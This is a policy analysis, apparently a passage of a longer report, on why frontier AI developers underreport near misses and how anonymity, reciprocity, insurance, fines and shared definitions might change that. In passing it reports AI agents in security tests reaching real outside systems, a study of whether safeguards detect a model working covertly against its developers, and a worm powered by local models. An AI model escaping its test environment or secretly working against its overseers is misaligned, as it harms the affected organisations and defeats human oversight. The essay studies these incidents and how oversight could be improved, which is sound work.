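Shared definitions do not give anyone a reason to report. In a simple example, five companies each have one near miss. A report leaves its sender 3 units worse off, through engineers' time, legal risk and embarrassment, and each of the other four companies 1 unit better off.

| Number of others that report | Result for a company that reports | Result for a company that withholds |
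|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, a company gains 3 by withholding its reports. If all five withhold, each ends up with 0. If all five report, each gains 4 from the others' reports and loses 3 by reporting, which leaves it with 1. An agreement to report would therefore benefit all five, but each would still have a reason to break it.

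#### Anonymity

Suppose that a company loses 3 by filing a report, and that removing names reduces this loss to 1. If everyone reports, each company's net gain rises from 1 to 3. But a company still avoids a loss of 1 by withholding its report. Anonymity alone therefore does not solve the problem, though it means that any other remedy has to offset a loss of only 1 instead of 3.

#### Reciprocity

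An exchange can follow ORX and send reports only to companies that contribute. A company that withholds its reports then gets 0. If the other four contribute, it gains 1 by joining them.

Without anonymity, the exchange is fragile. If one of the five companies leaves, the remaining four each gain 3 from the others' reports and lose 3 by sharing their own, so they come out even. If two leave, the other three each have a net loss of 1. The exchange could also fail to start, because nobody wants to report first. Exchange and anonymity work much better together, because each company then loses only 1 by reporting, and three companies would still each have a net gain of 1.

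Companies that expect to share for years have another reason to cooperate. Suppose the five exchange reports every month and stop sharing with any company they catch withholding. A company that cheats gains 3 once and then loses 1 in every later month, so it ends up worse off if the exchange would have lasted more than three further months. But the others have to notice the cheating, and a company that hides its near misses sends the same empty report as one that had none.

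#### Insurers and shared liability

An insurer could give a discount to developers that report. At the original cost, a discount worth more than 3 would make reporting the better choice whatever the others did. With anonymity, a discount over 1 would be enough. The insurer might find this worthwhile if it covered several developers, because a report from one could prevent claims from the others.

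Shared liability has a weaker effect. If the five companies split all accident costs equally, a report that prevented a total of 4 in accident costs at the other companies would save its sender 0.8. The net cost of reporting would fall from 3 to 2.2, so a company would still do better by not reporting.

#### A legal duty

A fine deters companies from withholding reports if the expected penalty exceeds the cost of reporting. If inspectors find one withheld report in ten, the fine has to be more than 30. If evaluators with access to a company's logs find half of them, a fine of just over 6 is enough. Better inspection can therefore replace very large fines.

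Inspectors cannot rely on victims to report incidents. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic could contact had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

#### When one company looks harder

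The example assumes that every company finds the same number of near misses. Suppose instead that company A has the best monitoring and finds ten, while the other four find two each. If they all report, A loses 30 by sharing its own reports and gains 8 from the others' reports, a net loss of 22. Each of the others loses 6 and gains 16, a net gain of 10. A's reports provide most of the benefit to the other companies, but they also make A look the least safe.

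An exchange could correct this by charging members that send little and paying for useful reports, or by requiring a minimum standard of monitoring. Rewarding companies for the number of reports they send would encourage them to send trivial ones.

### Which developers have joined which scheme

By early December 2026, frontier developers had joined several overlapping schemes, none of which required them to exchange near misses from a common list. In September, six companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. In November, the French government announced a joint text on independent assessments and better incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) names four of the text's seven corporate signatories and notes that the announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic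 AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that those three companies hope to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

The table also includes the FMF's private exchange, the alliance behind the SAFE proposal, and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. "Not named" means the published account lists only some of the participants.

| Developer | FMF exchange | SAFE's alliance | White House accord | EU safety chapter | Paris text | Planned standards body |
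|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not named | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Not named | No | Yes | Not named | No |
| xAI | No | Not named | Yes, through SpaceX | Yes | Not named | No |
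| Mistral AI | No | Not named | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The FMF exchange comes closest to what a common list would need, because six of these eight developers already share technical information through it. The planned standards body would be smaller. In the five-company example, the other companies gained 4 from a report and the company that filed it lost 3. With three companies, the others would gain only 2, so sharing would leave the group worse off unless anonymity or legal protection reduced the reporting company's loss to less than 2.

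Five developers (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI) also have testing agreements with the US government, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements cover research and model testing, not a duty to report what happened during a company's own runs.

### How far the developers might go

#### Shared wording is close

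Before the summer's break-ins, rivals Anthropic and Microsoft both argued in submissions to NIST that existing federal definitions of an incident do not fit an agent that has permission to use a system and causes harm with it. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviewed the companies' submissions.

NIST has since supplied definitions, with outside help. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of Task Group 8, part of a NIST consortium, commented on the October guidance. The group focuses on what agents can do and how to monitor and contain them. ExecutiveGov does not name the commenters, but NIST lists Amazon and Anthropic as members of the wider consortium.

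Governments are also looking for common terms. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot that would begin with shared incident categories. In The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he points out that near misses may not trigger existing reporting rules but can still offer lessons. Agreement on a definition is the most likely kind, because a developer gives up little by adopting one.

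#### A shared list has an opening in the accord

Signatories of the White House accord met officials on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for making sure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for internal controls.

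Entry 3 of the draft list also covers unexpected access. If the six companies agree on a minimum set of events before writing their own processes, their auditors can all check whether each company records those events, rather than checking six different things. The dates leave little time for a full Delphi survey, but a few entries would be enough to begin with.

The accord would not by itself give anyone else access to those records. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, it requires companies to find and fix safety problems but does not require them to notify regulators or set deadlines for doing so.

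OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September that the three largest developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had already been working together for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). A standards body would be an obvious place to write a list. The oil companies' experience suggests that members would agree most easily on events they already had to disclose. It also suggests that employees, victims and independent researchers would need votes from the start to argue for including more events.

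#### Shared thresholds depend on what companies can see

A rule that companies must report every attempt to get past a gateway is of little use if one company checks its logs daily and another checks monthly. Outside evaluators could help make monitoring more consistent. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models, data and monitoring systems. METR will assess how well OpenAI monitors its largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine whether existing safeguards would detect a model working covertly against its developers.

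If evaluators did the same at other companies, they could compare how many planted events each monitor caught and help detect withheld reports. None of the four evaluators has the job of comparing OpenAI's near misses with a rival's, and companies might object to the same evaluator seeing both companies' confidential systems.

Participants in NIST's May workshop said that keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators conflicts with protecting the private information in them, according to MeriTalk. For example, a log of an agent's attempt to open a medical database may contain patients' names. Developers could share the features that determine whether an event crosses a threshold, such as the type of target and the safeguard that failed, and let an evaluator check the original records.

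#### Comparable published counts are the least likely

Publishing figures can hurt a company. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". According to National Law Review, the federal guidance does not discuss legal privilege, so a company that follows it has no assurance about who can obtain its reports.

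Stock-market listings make this harder. Hoefer notes that Anthropic filed for its offering in the same month it disclosed the visa applications. A company about to sell shares has a commercial reason not to publish a rate that makes it look worse than a rival with weaker monitors. Exchanging the rates confidentially avoids most of that commercial harm.

Companies would also have to agree on how to count a problem they share. Irregular, which runs security tests for AI companies, traced its customers' public disclosures to the same fault in one test scenario, according to SC Media. If three developers used the scenario and each reported one near miss, a reader who added up the reports would count three faults. But if they filed a joint report, each company's record would be incomplete. An exchange could give the fault one reference number and list the affected runs at each company separately.

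Aviation and nuclear power publish comparable figures for events that outsiders can verify or that the law requires companies to report. Developers could start by reporting the number of confirmed cases in which an agent reached an outside system, per million runs with internet access, and add blocked attempts after evaluators have compared the developers' monitors.

### Why some developers now ask for a law

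On 30 November, several of the largest developers called for binding rules. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside companies. He argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". OpenAI's leaders asked for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, and Microsoft's head of AI said there was "no path forward without regulation".

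We would expect this from the five-company example. A company that loses by being the only one to report can gain if a law makes every company report, so it may sincerely support a mandate even if it opposes reporting first.

Large developers may also want rules for commercial reasons. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of the developers' safety concerns are genuine but thinks commercial interests also matter, since cheaper rivals are catching up. Either safety concerns or commercial interests would lead large developers to ask for rules. Whatever their motives, a short list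 of incidents that a small company can record with ordinary logging software would partly address Sacks's objection.

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first public call in September, no new laws had passed. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Another bill, described by ExecutiveGov, would create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no regulatory powers, which might make companies more willing to speak to it.

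### Developers outside the agreement

No Chinese developer is a named participant in any scheme in the table. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Delo points out that neither government receives the information it would need from its own companies. In China, several agencies share responsibility for AI, and many of the most qualified experts work at research institutes that have no power to demand a company's logs.

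Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer usually cannot see what users do with it or count near misses. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that these models urgently need independent incident reporting. It cites an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) and adapt its strategy as it spread.

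Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If that is right, a technique that an agent discovers behind one company's gateway in January could be within reach of a freely available model by May. An exchange limited to the largest developers could still give everyone else a few months' warning if it shared its lessons with them.

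For open models, reports would have to come from the organisations that run the agents or from those whose systems the agents try to enter. Wong's proposal allows for this, since he wants to learn from governments and businesses that use AI as well as from developers. A hospital or bank could report entry 3 from its own login records without access to the model's reasoning, but it would often not know which model made the attempt.
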